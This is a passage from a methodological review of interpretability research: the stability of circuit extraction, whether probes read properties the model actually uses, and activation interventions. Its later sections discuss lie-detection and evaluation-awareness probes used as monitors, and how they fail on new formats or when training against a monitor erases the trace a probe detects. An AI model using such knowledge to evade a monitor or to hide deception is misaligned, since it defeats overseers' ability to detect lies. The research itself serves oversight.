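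Chance and the researcher's choices can affect every step of an automated extraction, from scoring the edges and averaging the scores to applying a threshold and testing faithfulness. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat extraction as a problem of estimating an average from a sample. For an edge e, a clean prompt x and its corrupted version x′, they define the score as

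S(e, x, x′) = Y(x, with e taken from x′) − Y(x)

Here Y is the output measure, such as the logit difference. If patching an edge lowers the logit difference on a prompt from 3.0 to 2.6, the edge's score on that prompt is -0.4. The researcher wants the average score over all prompts of a certain kind but can only average over a few hundred or thousand of them, so chance affects the result.

The circuit also depends on the researcher's choices, such as whether to rank edges by the signed value of their effect or only by its size. Ranking by size keeps parts that push against the right answer, such as the negative name movers, while ranking by signed value puts them last. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) compared the two rankings for attention heads on 15 combinations of model and task. With EAP, average faithfulness was 0.53 when ranking by signed value and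 0.43 when ranking by size, on a scale that gives small circuits extra weight.

Researchers also have to choose the score threshold above which parts are included in the circuit. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, lowering the threshold generally brought faithfulness closer to 1, but adding parts sometimes made the circuit less faithful. A researcher who accepts the first circuit to reach a target such as 85% may therefore have picked one whose faithfulness would drop if a few more parts were added.

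The final test is also noisy. Rai and colleagues took a fixed circuit, resampled its 200 test prompts twice and compared the two faithfulness scores. For sequences of names, 95% of the differences were below a limit that ranged from 2.8 to 7.5 percentage points, and the limits were generally higher for entity binding. A gap of 3 percentage points between two circuits may therefore come from the test prompts alone. The score also depends on the ablation method, as Miller and colleagues showed with three published circuits, so a target of 85% can be easy to reach with one method and hard with another.

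### How much an edge's effect varies

An edge's score can vary between prompts because its effect varies or because the estimate is inaccurate. To separate these causes, Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on each prompt. They used the indirect-object task and "greater-than", in which the model must predict a later year than the one in the prompt. Exact measurement takes two runs per edge and prompt. With GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges, 1,000 prompts would take about 65 million runs, so the team checked only one small model this way.

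The standard deviation of an edge's exact effect across prompts was often close to half its mean. If an edge's average effect was 0.10, its effect would typically range from about 0.05 to 0.15. The standard deviation of EAP's estimates often exceeded their mean, so an edge could seem helpful on one prompt and harmful on another.

These figures describe single prompts, and averages over many prompts are much more precise. Suppose an edge has a mean effect of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.10. Over 100 prompts, the standard error of its average is 0.10 / √100 = 0.01, which is small enough to distinguish the edge from one with no effect, but not from one with a true mean of 0.09. If both edges vary equally and independently, the weaker edge has the higher average in about a quarter of samples. With 1,000 prompts, this happens in about 1% of samples.

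A threshold turns such small errors into large differences, because it either includes an edge in the circuit or leaves it out. If many edges have scores near the threshold, two samples of prompts can give different circuits even when the strongest edges are the same in both. Using more prompts reduces this problem but can't correct scores that are consistently too high or too low.

### Repeating the extraction

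To see how much whole circuits vary, Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap. They drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts with replacement, so some prompts occurred several times and others not at all, and extracted a circuit from each. They also extracted circuits from newly generated prompts and from paraphrases. The experiments covered GPT-2 small and both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B, on the two tasks above and on subject-verb agreement, in which the model must choose between a singular and a plural verb.

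They compared the circuits by their Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number of different edges they contain together. If two circuits have 20 edges each and share 14, they contain 26 different edges, so the index is 14/26, or 0.54, although each circuit contains 70% of the other. Two such circuits would have to share 18 edges to reach 0.8.

| Change to the prompts | Mean Jaccard index, all results | Mean over the five combinations tested in all three ways |
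|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.561 | 0.43 |
| Newly generated prompts | 0.790 | 0.75 |
| Paraphrases | 0.799 | 0.80 |

The last column, calculated from the paper's detailed results, gives a fairer comparison because the team did not paraphrase the agreement prompts. Either way, the order is surprising, since paraphrasing changes the prompts more than resampling does. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to rewording than individual edges are to sampling. But the conditions may differ in other ways. On the indirect-object task, the circuits from Llama-3.2-1B gave a different output from the full model on 66% of prompts under the bootstrap, but on only 15% with newly generated prompts. The bootstrap repeats some prompts and leaves out others, which seems unlikely to cause such a large gap.

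Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable if its mean Jaccard index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. Of the eight combinations of model and task in their table of bootstrap results, seven score between 0.33 and 0.69. Only GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement meets the standard, with a score of 1.00, and its circuit has just one edge. This example shows why the index should be reported with the circuit's size and faithfulness, since a search that always returned the whole model would also score 1.00.

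A circuit is non-identifiable if even unlimited data could not single it out from the alternatives. Instability alone doesn't establish this, because it may come from too few prompts or a poor estimate. Méloux and colleagues stress that their results are consistent with non-identifiability but don't prove it. For GPT-2 small, the overlaps between circuits sometimes fell into separate clusters. This would happen if the search alternated between distinct circuits, but a few borderline edges could also cause it.

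One way to test whether sampling noise explains the differences between extracted circuits is to repeat the extraction with more and more prompts. If the overlap keeps rising towards 1, noise was probably the main cause. But even a perfectly stable circuit need not be the only good one. If two circuits explain the behaviour equally well and the method always selects the same one, repeating the extraction won't reveal the other.

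A better scoring method can remove some of the instability. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) introduces one called CEAP and tests it on the same three tasks with four GPT-2 and Pythia models. The researchers drew four separate sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and extracted a circuit from each. The CEAP circuits overlapped with one another more than the EAP-IG circuits did and were about as faithful. Since the models and tasks were the same, the extra disagreement among the EAP-IG circuits came from the scoring method.

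### Changing the settings

Méloux and colleagues also kept the prompts fixed and changed the extraction settings. For the instruction-tuned Llama model on the greater-than task, they compared seven circuits with the median circuit, a typical member of the group. The median circuit came from EAP-IG with summed scores and mean ablation. When they switched to median scores and to activations from corrupted prompts, the resulting circuit had a Jaccard index of only 0.086 with the median circuit.

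The index of 0.086 is low partly because the circuits differ in size. The median circuit had 28 edges and the other had 10, and they shared three (3/35). Even if all ten had been in the median circuit, the index would have been only 0.36 (10/28). When the team changed only the source of the replacement activations and kept the summed scores, they got a 16-edge circuit with an index of 0.571 (16/28), which means all 16 edges were in the median circuit. Dividing the number of shared edges by the size of the smaller circuit shows the difference more clearly, giving 1.0 for the 16-edge circuit and 0.3 for the 10-edge one.

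The 10-edge and 28-edge circuits disagreed with the full model about equally often, on 20% and 19% of prompts. All five circuits that used activations from corrupted prompts had the same 20% error, although they ranged from 10 to 23 edges. On the indirect-object task, the corresponding five had 3 to 12 edges and all had an error of 69%. The model could have several interchangeable circuits, but the identical errors within each task suggest that circuits this small may contribute so little that the output mostly reflects the ablated remainder of the model. Comparing them with an empty circuit would settle this. Until then, the lowest overlaps are weak evidence about circuits that reproduce the behaviour well.

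The team also varied several settings at once on GPT-2 small and obtained 330 circuits for the greater-than task. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit, so every search excluded the same 99% or so as unimportant. The searches often differed in which of the 464 they kept, and even the most common edge appeared in only 91.5% of the circuits.

A researcher can report how often each edge appears across these circuits instead of choosing one circuit. *CIRCUS* (2026) does this across a range of settings and sorts edges into core, contingent and noise. Results from Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that these frequencies are informative. Edges common to all five of their word-frequency conditions also recurred when they redrew the prompts, while edges found in only one condition appeared in one or two of three draws. The frequencies still depend on which settings the researcher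 includes. If nine of ten settings use the same estimate, an error in that estimate can make an edge look like part of the core. *CIRCUS* tested the approach only on models with 1 to 2 billion parameters and short factual prompts.

Combining many extractions can also produce a single stable circuit. *Certified Circuits* (2026) does this for image classifiers, using 1,000 random deletion masks per run. Across 40 runs with different random seeds, the circuits for 100 image classes had a mean overlap of 0.973. This shows that the procedure adds little randomness, but not that it would work equally well on language models.

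### Three runs that agreed

Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, used EAP-IG and obtained much more stable circuits than Méloux and colleagues did with the same method. They studied how a model predicts whether a person or a thing should come next. "The bridge was inspected by the" should be followed by a person, such as "engineer", while "The bridge was flooded by the" should be followed by a thing, such as "storm". They extracted circuits from GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B, using three samples of prompts for each model. Within each model, the three circuits had Jaccard indices between 0.8 and 1.0 and were equally faithful at equal size.

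The agreement is unlikely to come from reusing the same prompts. Each sample contained 500 of more than 4,000 eligible prompt pairs, so two random samples would share only about 50 or 60. Model size doesn't explain the agreement either. Méloux and colleagues found less stable circuits in Llama-3.2-1B than in GPT-2 small, but three of the models in the animacy study are larger than both.

However, the prompts were unusually uniform. They all used the template "The [noun] was [verb] by the", and Punzo and colleagues kept only pairs on which the model clearly favored words for people in one version and words for things in the other. The models passed the basic version of this test on only 45% to 50% of the pairs. How much each edge matters may vary less across prompts that a model handles confidently.

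The output measure was probably less noisy too. Punzo and colleagues took the average logit of at least 400 nouns for people and subtracted the average for a similar number of nouns for things, instead of comparing two names. An edge that affects only one word, such as "captain" in a sentence about a ship, hardly changes this measure.

The circuits were also much larger. Punzo and colleagues increased the size until faithfulness reached 85%, which took about 1,300 edge groups in GPT-2 small and 16,800 in Llama. A group contains all the edges between the same two components, and its score is the sum of their absolute scores. If one run finds that a head reads a signal mainly through the edge that determines where it attends, and another finds that it does so through the edge that determines what it copies, the two results involve different edges but the same group.

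The study did not vary these conditions one at a time, so it can't show which of them matters most. Extracting circuits of the same size from the same groups on the indirect-object task would be a good first test. The result also comes from only three runs per model, while Méloux and colleagues recommend 100 resamples. Stable circuits can still depend heavily on their prompts. When Punzo and colleagues changed both the sentences and the kind of answer, GPT-2's circuit was right on 5% of prompts, compared with 86% for the full model.

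### Stable circuits that are not specific

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested whether circuits recur across prompts and whether they are specific to their task. The second test matters because a search that always returned the parts a model needs for everything would be perfectly stable but would reveal nothing about a particular task. They used five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, indirect objects, a multiple-choice task about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science questions.

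For each of 1,000 prompts per task, the highest-scoring 10% of components formed that prompt's circuit. The task circuit consisted of the components that appeared in at least half of these prompt circuits. The analysis was then repeated with individual neurons, the units inside an MLP block. Each model has more than 200,000 neurons.

The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is set to zero, minus the average loss from zeroing each of the other five tasks' circuits. If zeroing the addition circuit lowers addition accuracy by 60 points and zeroing the others lowers it by 59 points on average, the gap is 1 point. The results below are for EAP-IG.

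| Measure | Components | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a prompt's circuit that is also in the task circuit (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Specificity gap | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

The component circuits recur across prompts, but removing a task's own circuit hurts performance on that task hardly more than removing another task's circuit. The neuron circuits are much more specific to their tasks, though few of their neurons recur across prompts. The neuron circuit for indirect objects is an exception to this specificity, because removing it did not change accuracy on that task.

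MLP blocks account for much of the overlap between component circuits. In the two Gemma models, they made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the circuits that EAP-IG found. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six task circuits: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of those heads mostly attended to the marker at the beginning of the text, which suggests a general role.

The extraction method affected which components were in the circuit more than the task did. Li and Subramani repeated the extraction with relevance patching (RelP), which also multiplies an activation difference by a gradient but calculates the gradient by different rules. The component circuits from EAP-IG and RelP for the same task had a Jaccard index of only 0.23, compared with 0.56 for EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks. The RelP circuits were also somewhat more specific, with a gap of 5.4 points, so the figure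 of 0.7 partly reflects the method.

A correct circuit can still show a small gap. If a model needs certain MLP blocks to process any text, a complete addition circuit should include them. Removing many such blocks could also damage the model so badly that any difference between tasks disappears. Li and Subramani used mean ablation to test whether setting activations to zero caused the small gap, but the gap for EAP-IG rose only to 1.6 points.

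They did find some components specific to addition. Removing only the addition circuit's components that were absent from the circuit it was compared with reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks. For the remaining tasks, removing the corresponding components hurt other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more. Sparse dictionary features, which they tested only on Gemma 2 2B, were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent across prompts.

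Merullo and colleagues (2024) found that the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Medium shares 78% of its attention heads with the circuit for a task about coloured objects, and took this as evidence of a shared algorithm. Li and Subramani point out that the shared heads might be ones that every task needs. To distinguish these explanations, researchers should also compare the circuit with those for unrelated tasks.

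A separate test compares the circuit with random components of the same type and number, to check whether it matters more than an arbitrary part of the model of equal size. The Boolean logic circuits recurred across prompts but did little better than random components on this test. Many of the other component circuits passed it but had a specificity gap close to zero, so a study needs both comparisons.

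### Backup components

Scores for single components can also be misleading because a model may compensate for a missing part, as GPT-2 small does with its backup name movers. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) also found that when one attention layer was ablated during factual recall, another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and might be expected to encourage backups.

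Suppose a name mover head adds 2.0 to the logit difference, and a backup head adds 1.5 only when the name mover is ablated. Ablating the name mover then lowers the logit difference by only 0.5, a quarter of the name mover's contribution, so a threshold of 1.0 would exclude it from the circuit. Averaging over more prompts would not help, because the backup compensates on every prompt.

McGrath and colleagues also found that late MLP blocks lower the score of the model's most likely token. If an ablation makes that token less likely, these blocks may lower its score less, which would hide part of the ablation's effect even without a backup head.

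Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that compensation can reverse the ranking of groups of heads. When they patched each group in GPT-2 small separately, the backup name movers had an effect of 0.74 and the name movers only 0.14. They then repeated the experiment while pinning some of the later components to their values from the clean run, so that those components could not compensate. Averaged over many choices of pinned components, the effect was 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups. The backups' 0.74 also suggests that they contribute something even while the name movers are working.

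Trying every combination of heads is impossible in a large model, so the team developed a search method called JuntaLearner. It gives each head a weight, draws groups of heads with higher-weighted heads more likely to be included, and patches all the heads in a group together. It then adjusts the weights to favour groups with large effects. The search starts with large groups, which may contain both a name mover and its backup, and gradually shrinks them to separate the important heads from the rest.

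The researchers tested JuntaLearner on five tasks in each of GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. One of their scores subtracts the average damage to other tasks from the damage to the intended task. The table shows this score averaged over the 15 combinations of model and task, again with extra weight on small circuits.

| Method | Damage to the intended task minus damage to others |
|---|---|
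| JuntaLearner, settings chosen for each task | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.48 |
| Exact patching of single heads, ranked by sign | 0.47 |
| EAP-IG, ranked by sign | 0.29 |
| EAP-IG, ranked by size | 0.20 |

With one setting per model, JuntaLearner did much better than EAP-IG but hardly better than exact patching of single heads. The result of 0.54 is harder to interpret because the researchers chose the settings using the same score they report. JuntaLearner's clearest advantage over exact patching is its speed on the largest model, where it took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for exact patching. It was slower than exact patching on the two smaller models.

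Most of the improvement in the search seems to come from patching groups. Starting with large groups and shrinking them improved every score on all three models compared with training on single heads. Pinning all the eligible later heads lowered every score on GPT-2 and Llama, while on Qwen it made the circuits more specific but less faithful. Pinning can correct the ranking in a known circuit, but it may create combinations of activations that ordinary prompts do not produce.

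Punzo and colleagues searched for backup circuits by deleting the animacy circuit from each model and running EAP-IG on the remaining edges. No new circuit had a faithfulness above 0.0005. When they deleted only the 20 highest-scoring edge groups, the best new circuit reached 0.056. They concluded that the original edges were probably necessary, but noted that a backup might be spread over many edges or be detectable only with a different output measure.

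The search may have had little chance of finding a backup circuit. One of the highest-scoring connections runs from the input to the first MLP block, and much of the model's later processing may depend on it. Ablating the top 20 groups in the otherwise complete models reduced faithfulness to between 0.014 and 0.056, which left little behaviour for another circuit to reproduce. Ablating other sets of 20 high-ranking groups left faithfulness at 0.58 or more. This shows that the top 20 are unusually important, but not that they are specific to animacy. Measuring how much their removal damages an unrelated task would help to show whether they are.

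## Reading a property with a probe: present or used

Circuit extraction starts from a behaviour and looks for the parts of the model that produce it, whereas probing starts from a property of the text, such as whether a statement is true. A probe can read that property accurately even if the model doesn't use it.

### Training a linear probe

The most common kind of probe is a linear probe, which calculates

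p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the activation, w contains one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and σ turns the sum w·h + b into a probability p. If h is (2, −1), w is (1.5, 0.5) and b is −1, the sum is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and p is about 0.82. Training adjusts w and b so that p is high for texts with the property and low for the others.

Researchers test a probe on new texts because high accuracy on the training texts means little. Jin and Harrasse point out in *Towards a Causal Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models* that vectors with this many dimensions are easy to separate even when the labels are random.

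### Four possible cases

A probe can read a property that the model also uses. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) studied Othello-GPT, a model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. A linear probe recovered which player owned each disc, and changing this information in the activations changed the predicted moves to match.

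A probe can also read a property that the model does not use. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a probe on the final activations of BERT, an early transformer language model. The probe recognised with 85% accuracy whether a word started a phrase, but removing this information did not make BERT's word predictions any worse.

A model can use information that a linear probe recovers poorly. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports an example in vision transformers that count the objects in an image. In the middle layers, patching the activations for the parts of the image that contain objects affected the answer, although linear probes recovered the count only weakly from those activations. In the final layers, probes recovered the count well from the activations for the same parts of the image, but patching those activations had little effect.

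A property can be neither readable nor used at a given position. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the activation at "Mary" cannot encode which name will repeat, because the repetition comes later in the sentence. If each name is equally likely to repeat, a probe at that position does no better than chance.

### Control labels

A probe can score well because it has memorised the answers for particular words. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures this by training the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels. The main task was to assign each word one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same in all sentences, so "bank" might always have tag 17. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising which word has which tag. The probe's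 selectivity is its accuracy on the main task minus its accuracy on the control task.

Consider two probes with made-up scores.

| Probe | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 85% | 10 points |
| B | 90% | 60% | 30 points |

Probe A is more accurate but gives weaker evidence that the activations represent parts of speech. It learns arbitrary labels almost as well as real ones, so it may have learned the parts of speech word by word. Probe B is much worse at memorising, so its 90% accuracy is harder to explain that way. The subtraction measures only how much probe A could have memorised, not how much it did.

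Hewitt and Liang found a similar contrast on ELMo, a language model that predates BERT. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, while a small neural network with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Reducing the hidden units to ten lowered the network's accuracy to 97.2% on real tags and 80.6% on random ones.

Control accuracy also depends on the activations, since a probe can memorise words only if the activations identify them. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a related objection. Its prompt-based probe scored 74% on random tags, so it looked the least selective of the probes compared, but other tests in the paper suggested the opposite.

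Researchers should choose control labels that preserve the shortcut they suspect a probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a written chain of reasoning will succeed. Patches from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well using position alone. One of the controls shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position, which keeps the relationship between position and success but breaks any other relationship between the activations and the labels.

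The study measures performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On average, the real probes beat the shuffled controls by 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so they had learned more than position.

### Removing the property

Control labels test the probe, but they can't show whether the model uses the property. Elazar and colleagues tested this by removing the property, a method they call amnesic probing. They trained a linear probe, removed the directions it relied on from the activations, and trained another on what remained. They repeated this until a probe did barely better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered activations to BERT's output layer and measured how often it predicted the right word.

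| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction before removal | After removal | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical relation to another word | 76.0% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

The probes read phrase starts and parts of speech about equally well, but of the two, only parts of speech damaged word prediction when removed. The last column shows how much damage to expect from removing the same number of directions, whichever they are. For grammatical relations, the number of directions removed explains most of the drop, because the procedure removed 738 and left very little of the activation.

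The phrase-start result applies only to the model's last step. BERT may have used the information in earlier layers, as Elazar and colleagues suggest. The procedure can also remove unrelated information. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, found that two newer methods remove a property with less damage to other information.

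A model can contain information that its task doesn't require. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from the resulting model with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% from a model trained on an ordinary sample of the same size.

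Much of this information came from the word vectors, which were pretrained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues initialized a similar model with random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, where chance is 50%. A language model trained to predict all kinds of text is even more likely to represent properties that are irrelevant to the prompt a researcher is studying.

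### The Othello board

The Othello experiments show how a probe finding can gain causal support. A legal move in Othello must trap some of the opponent's discs, so it depends on the colours on the board. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained Othello-GPT on lists of moves without giving it the board or the rules. They trained probes to recover whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares, while small neural networks were wrong on as few as 1.7%. On an untrained copy of the model, the same neural networks were wrong on about 26%, so the probes had not simply computed the board from the list of moves.

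Nanda and colleagues showed that the linear probes had failed because of how the discs were labelled. When they labelled the discs "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move, a linear probe was right on 99.6% of squares. A disc's colour depends on both its owner and whose turn it is, and no weighted sum of these two facts gives the colour. A poor score from a linear probe may therefore mean only that the researcher chose the wrong labels.

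Both teams then tested whether the model uses the board. They changed the activations so that the probe's output for one square changed, and compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Nanda and colleagues did this by adding the probe's direction to the activations. In their test, the predictions averaged 2.72 errors against the altered board without the change and 0.10 with it.

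This is strong evidence that the board affects the moves, but the model may not always need the whole board. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues found that the correct moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board did. They suggest that a simpler route may be enough when few squares are empty. In these late positions, changing the board still changed the moves, with an average of 0.11 errors, so the two routes may operate together.

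### Truth and lies in newer models

Many recent probes are meant to detect false statements or lies. A common test is to train a probe on simple statements and test it on their negations. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes for simple facts were almost perfect from layer 4 onwards. On negated versions of the same facts, probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, meaning they ranked false statements above true ones almost every time. This could happen if a probe detected that "Paris" and "France" belong together, since it would then score the false statement "Paris is not in France" as true.

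Probes from the middle layers transferred to negations. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) argues that success on negations depends more on the model than on the probe, although it counts any AUROC above 0.5 as success.

A probe tested on new topics can still rely on a shortcut. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on a small Qwen model's lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But all the prompts for lies used the same role-play template, while the honest prompts were short, direct questions, so the probe may have learned to recognise the template, as *Rift* acknowledges.

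*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested probes across different kinds of lies as well as different topics. On Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, probes scored above 0.95 on the kind of data they were trained on and transferred well between five kinds of truth, such as logical and fictional. They scored only about 0.55 when the model changed its answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them, so the failed transfers don't prove that the model has no general truth direction. However, a probe trained on known kinds of lies may still miss a new kind.

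The probes also scored about 0.55 when the prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest. Ying and colleagues count true statements as the lies in this case, because the user has asked for false ones. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) use nearly the opposite rule. They count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says in its normal role as an assistant, even if the answer suits the character the model is playing. A probe that detected lies perfectly under one definition could therefore fail under the other.

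Von Klinski and colleagues collected answers that Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B gave while playing flat-earthers, medieval physicians and other people with false beliefs. They tested eight earlier linear probes. Many failed, especially when the researchers placed both the true and the false answer after the same character description, so that the prompt no longer indicated the label.

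To find out what the probes had learned, the team built three datasets in which the false answer has a property that usually belongs to the true one. In one, earlier examples in the prompt make the false answer more likely. In another, the false answer matches what the character privately believes. In the third, the false answer follows an instruction that the true one breaks. When asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, for instance, the model gives either "[11]" or "(13)". Each of the eight probes failed on at least one dataset. A new linear probe, trained partly on true answers that conflict with instructions, passed all three, although the same team designed both the probe and the tests.

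### Awareness of being tested

Some researchers use probes to find out whether a model distinguishes a test from ordinary use. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), one probe had an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.517 for a random control, 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for the number of special characters. These comparisons rule out three simple explanations for the probe's score, but the probe could still be recognising what test questions usually look like.

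Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by varying a prompt's purpose and format separately. She trained one probe to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary chat and another on data that included both formats for both purposes. The table shows how many prompts each probe classified as tests.

| Prompts | Trained on benchmarks and chat | Trained on both formats |
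|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational prompts from a dialogue benchmark | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary user prompts | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User prompts rewritten in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The first probe had clearly learned the format. Rewriting user prompts in a formal tone without the benchmark format had almost no effect. The second probe no longer relies on format alone, but this doesn't prove that it detects the purpose. Its training and test prompts came from the same sources, so it may have learned to recognise each source. The opening line of a dialogue, which is all Devbunova used from the dialogue benchmark, gives little sign that it belongs to a test. Testing the probe on new benchmarks and new user prompts would help distinguish these explanations.

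*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tries to avoid the problem with 16 pairs of prompts matched in style, length and topic. One prompt in each pair suggests a test and the other ordinary use. Matching removes the difference in format, but a probe could still learn to detect words such as "benchmark".

### Comparing probes with causal effects

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared what a truth probe reads with what affects the model's answers. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements and told it to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly. They then ranked the features of a sparse dictionary in two ways: by how closely each feature matched the probe's direction, and by how strongly the model's preference for "True" over "False" responded to it. The top 100 features in each ranking had only 12 in common, although chance would give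 fewer than one.

The researchers then removed features and counted how many answers changed. On statements not used for the rankings, removing 28 features that ranked high in both changed 12.2% of answers. Removing 28 that ranked high only for the probe changed 8.5%, and removing random features changed 1.0%. The paper's headline figure of 27% comes from removing 54 features that ranked high in both, tested on the same statements used to rank them.

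The researchers had selected the shared features partly for their influence on the output, so their larger effect is unsurprising. The features that ranked high only for the probe are more informative. In the main experiment, removing them shifted the probe's reading almost five times as much as removing the shared features did, but changed fewer answers. The shared features didn't control honesty either, since removing them mostly changed "True" to "False" and didn't make the answers more accurate.

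Ying and colleagues made a similar comparison on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They added truth directions to the model's activations and measured the log-probability of a correct answer minus that of a wrong one. Directions specific to one kind of truth increased this difference by 0.05 on average, while a general direction reduced it by 0.07, even though it could be used to detect all the kinds. These effects are small, since an increase of 0.05 raises the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by only about 5%. The test used only factual questions, which favours directions learned from facts.

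Probe accuracy may not identify where to intervene. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports perfect probe accuracy at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, a model for text and images, but changing the activations had its largest effect at layer 5. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports two different sets of directions that classified the type of error on medical questions almost equally well (51.2% and 51.5%). Fixed changes along such directions did not correct the errors.

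### When a correlation is enough

A monitor may be able to rely on information that the model doesn't use. If an unused trace appears whenever the model lies and rarely otherwise, it can still trigger a useful warning. Ying and colleagues suggest that general truth directions may be useful for monitoring even if they can't steer the model.

A correlation is enough if the prompts in use resemble those in the tests and the error rates are acceptable for the purpose. Devbunova's first probe shows how a change of prompts can break the correlation. If 1% of a service's prompts were questions in benchmark format and the probe behaved as it did in her experiment, it would give about nine false alarms per 1,000 prompts. On an exam practice website where 80% of prompts had this format, it would give about 756 per 1,000. The correlation can also break if developers train the model to avoid setting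 off the monitor, because the model might lose the trace that the probe detects without lying any less.

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) recommend choosing a probe for a specific kind of deception. A single general probe improved the AUROC by 0.032, while matching probes to kinds of deception improved it by up to 0.108. The larger figure is an upper limit, because the researchers matched the probes after seeing the results. Tests on synthetic data suggest that a similar improvement is possible if the user knows in advance what kind of deception to expect. Specialized probes therefore help when the threat is well defined, but offer less protection against unfamiliar kinds of deception.

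### Testing a lie probe

A researcher who has trained a lie probe can first check it with control labels. One way is to give each question a random label, use that label for all its rewordings, then train a probe on some rewordings and test it on the rest. If the probe does nearly as well on the random labels as on the real ones, it may be recognising the questions. If some templates produce more lies than others, the researcher can shuffle the real labels within each template to measure how well the template alone predicts them.

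The next check needs data in which lying doesn't coincide with anything easier to detect. True and false answers should be equally common under each character description, in each format, and among answers that obey or break an instruction. The researcher then fixes the layer and the alarm threshold, and tests the probe on whole sources left out of training, including at least one new format and one new kind of lie. The researcher should report each source's score separately, because an average can hide a score far below 0.5, where the probe has the labels backwards.

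To claim that the model uses what the probe reads, the researcher must also change the activation along the probe's direction and compare the effect with that of equally large changes in random directions. Even a clear effect can come from a route the model doesn't normally use, and backup components can hide the effect of changing something the model does use. A probe used as a monitor doesn't need this causal test, but it still needs the test on new sources.

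## Intervening on activations: states the model does not normally enter

A successful intervention does not prove that the model normally uses what a probe reads, because the intervention may put the model in a state it does not normally enter. Suppose a researcher swaps the part of GPT-2 small's activation that supposedly records the order of two names, and the model then answers "John" instead of "Mary", as predicted. The swap changed the answer, but the model may not normally use this part to choose between the names.

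This conclusion assumes that later layers treat the altered activation like any other. But an intervention can create an activation that no ordinary prompt produces, and later layers may respond to it in a way they otherwise never do. In that case, the experiment shows that the researcher can control the answer, but not how the model normally produces it.

### Four ways to change an activation

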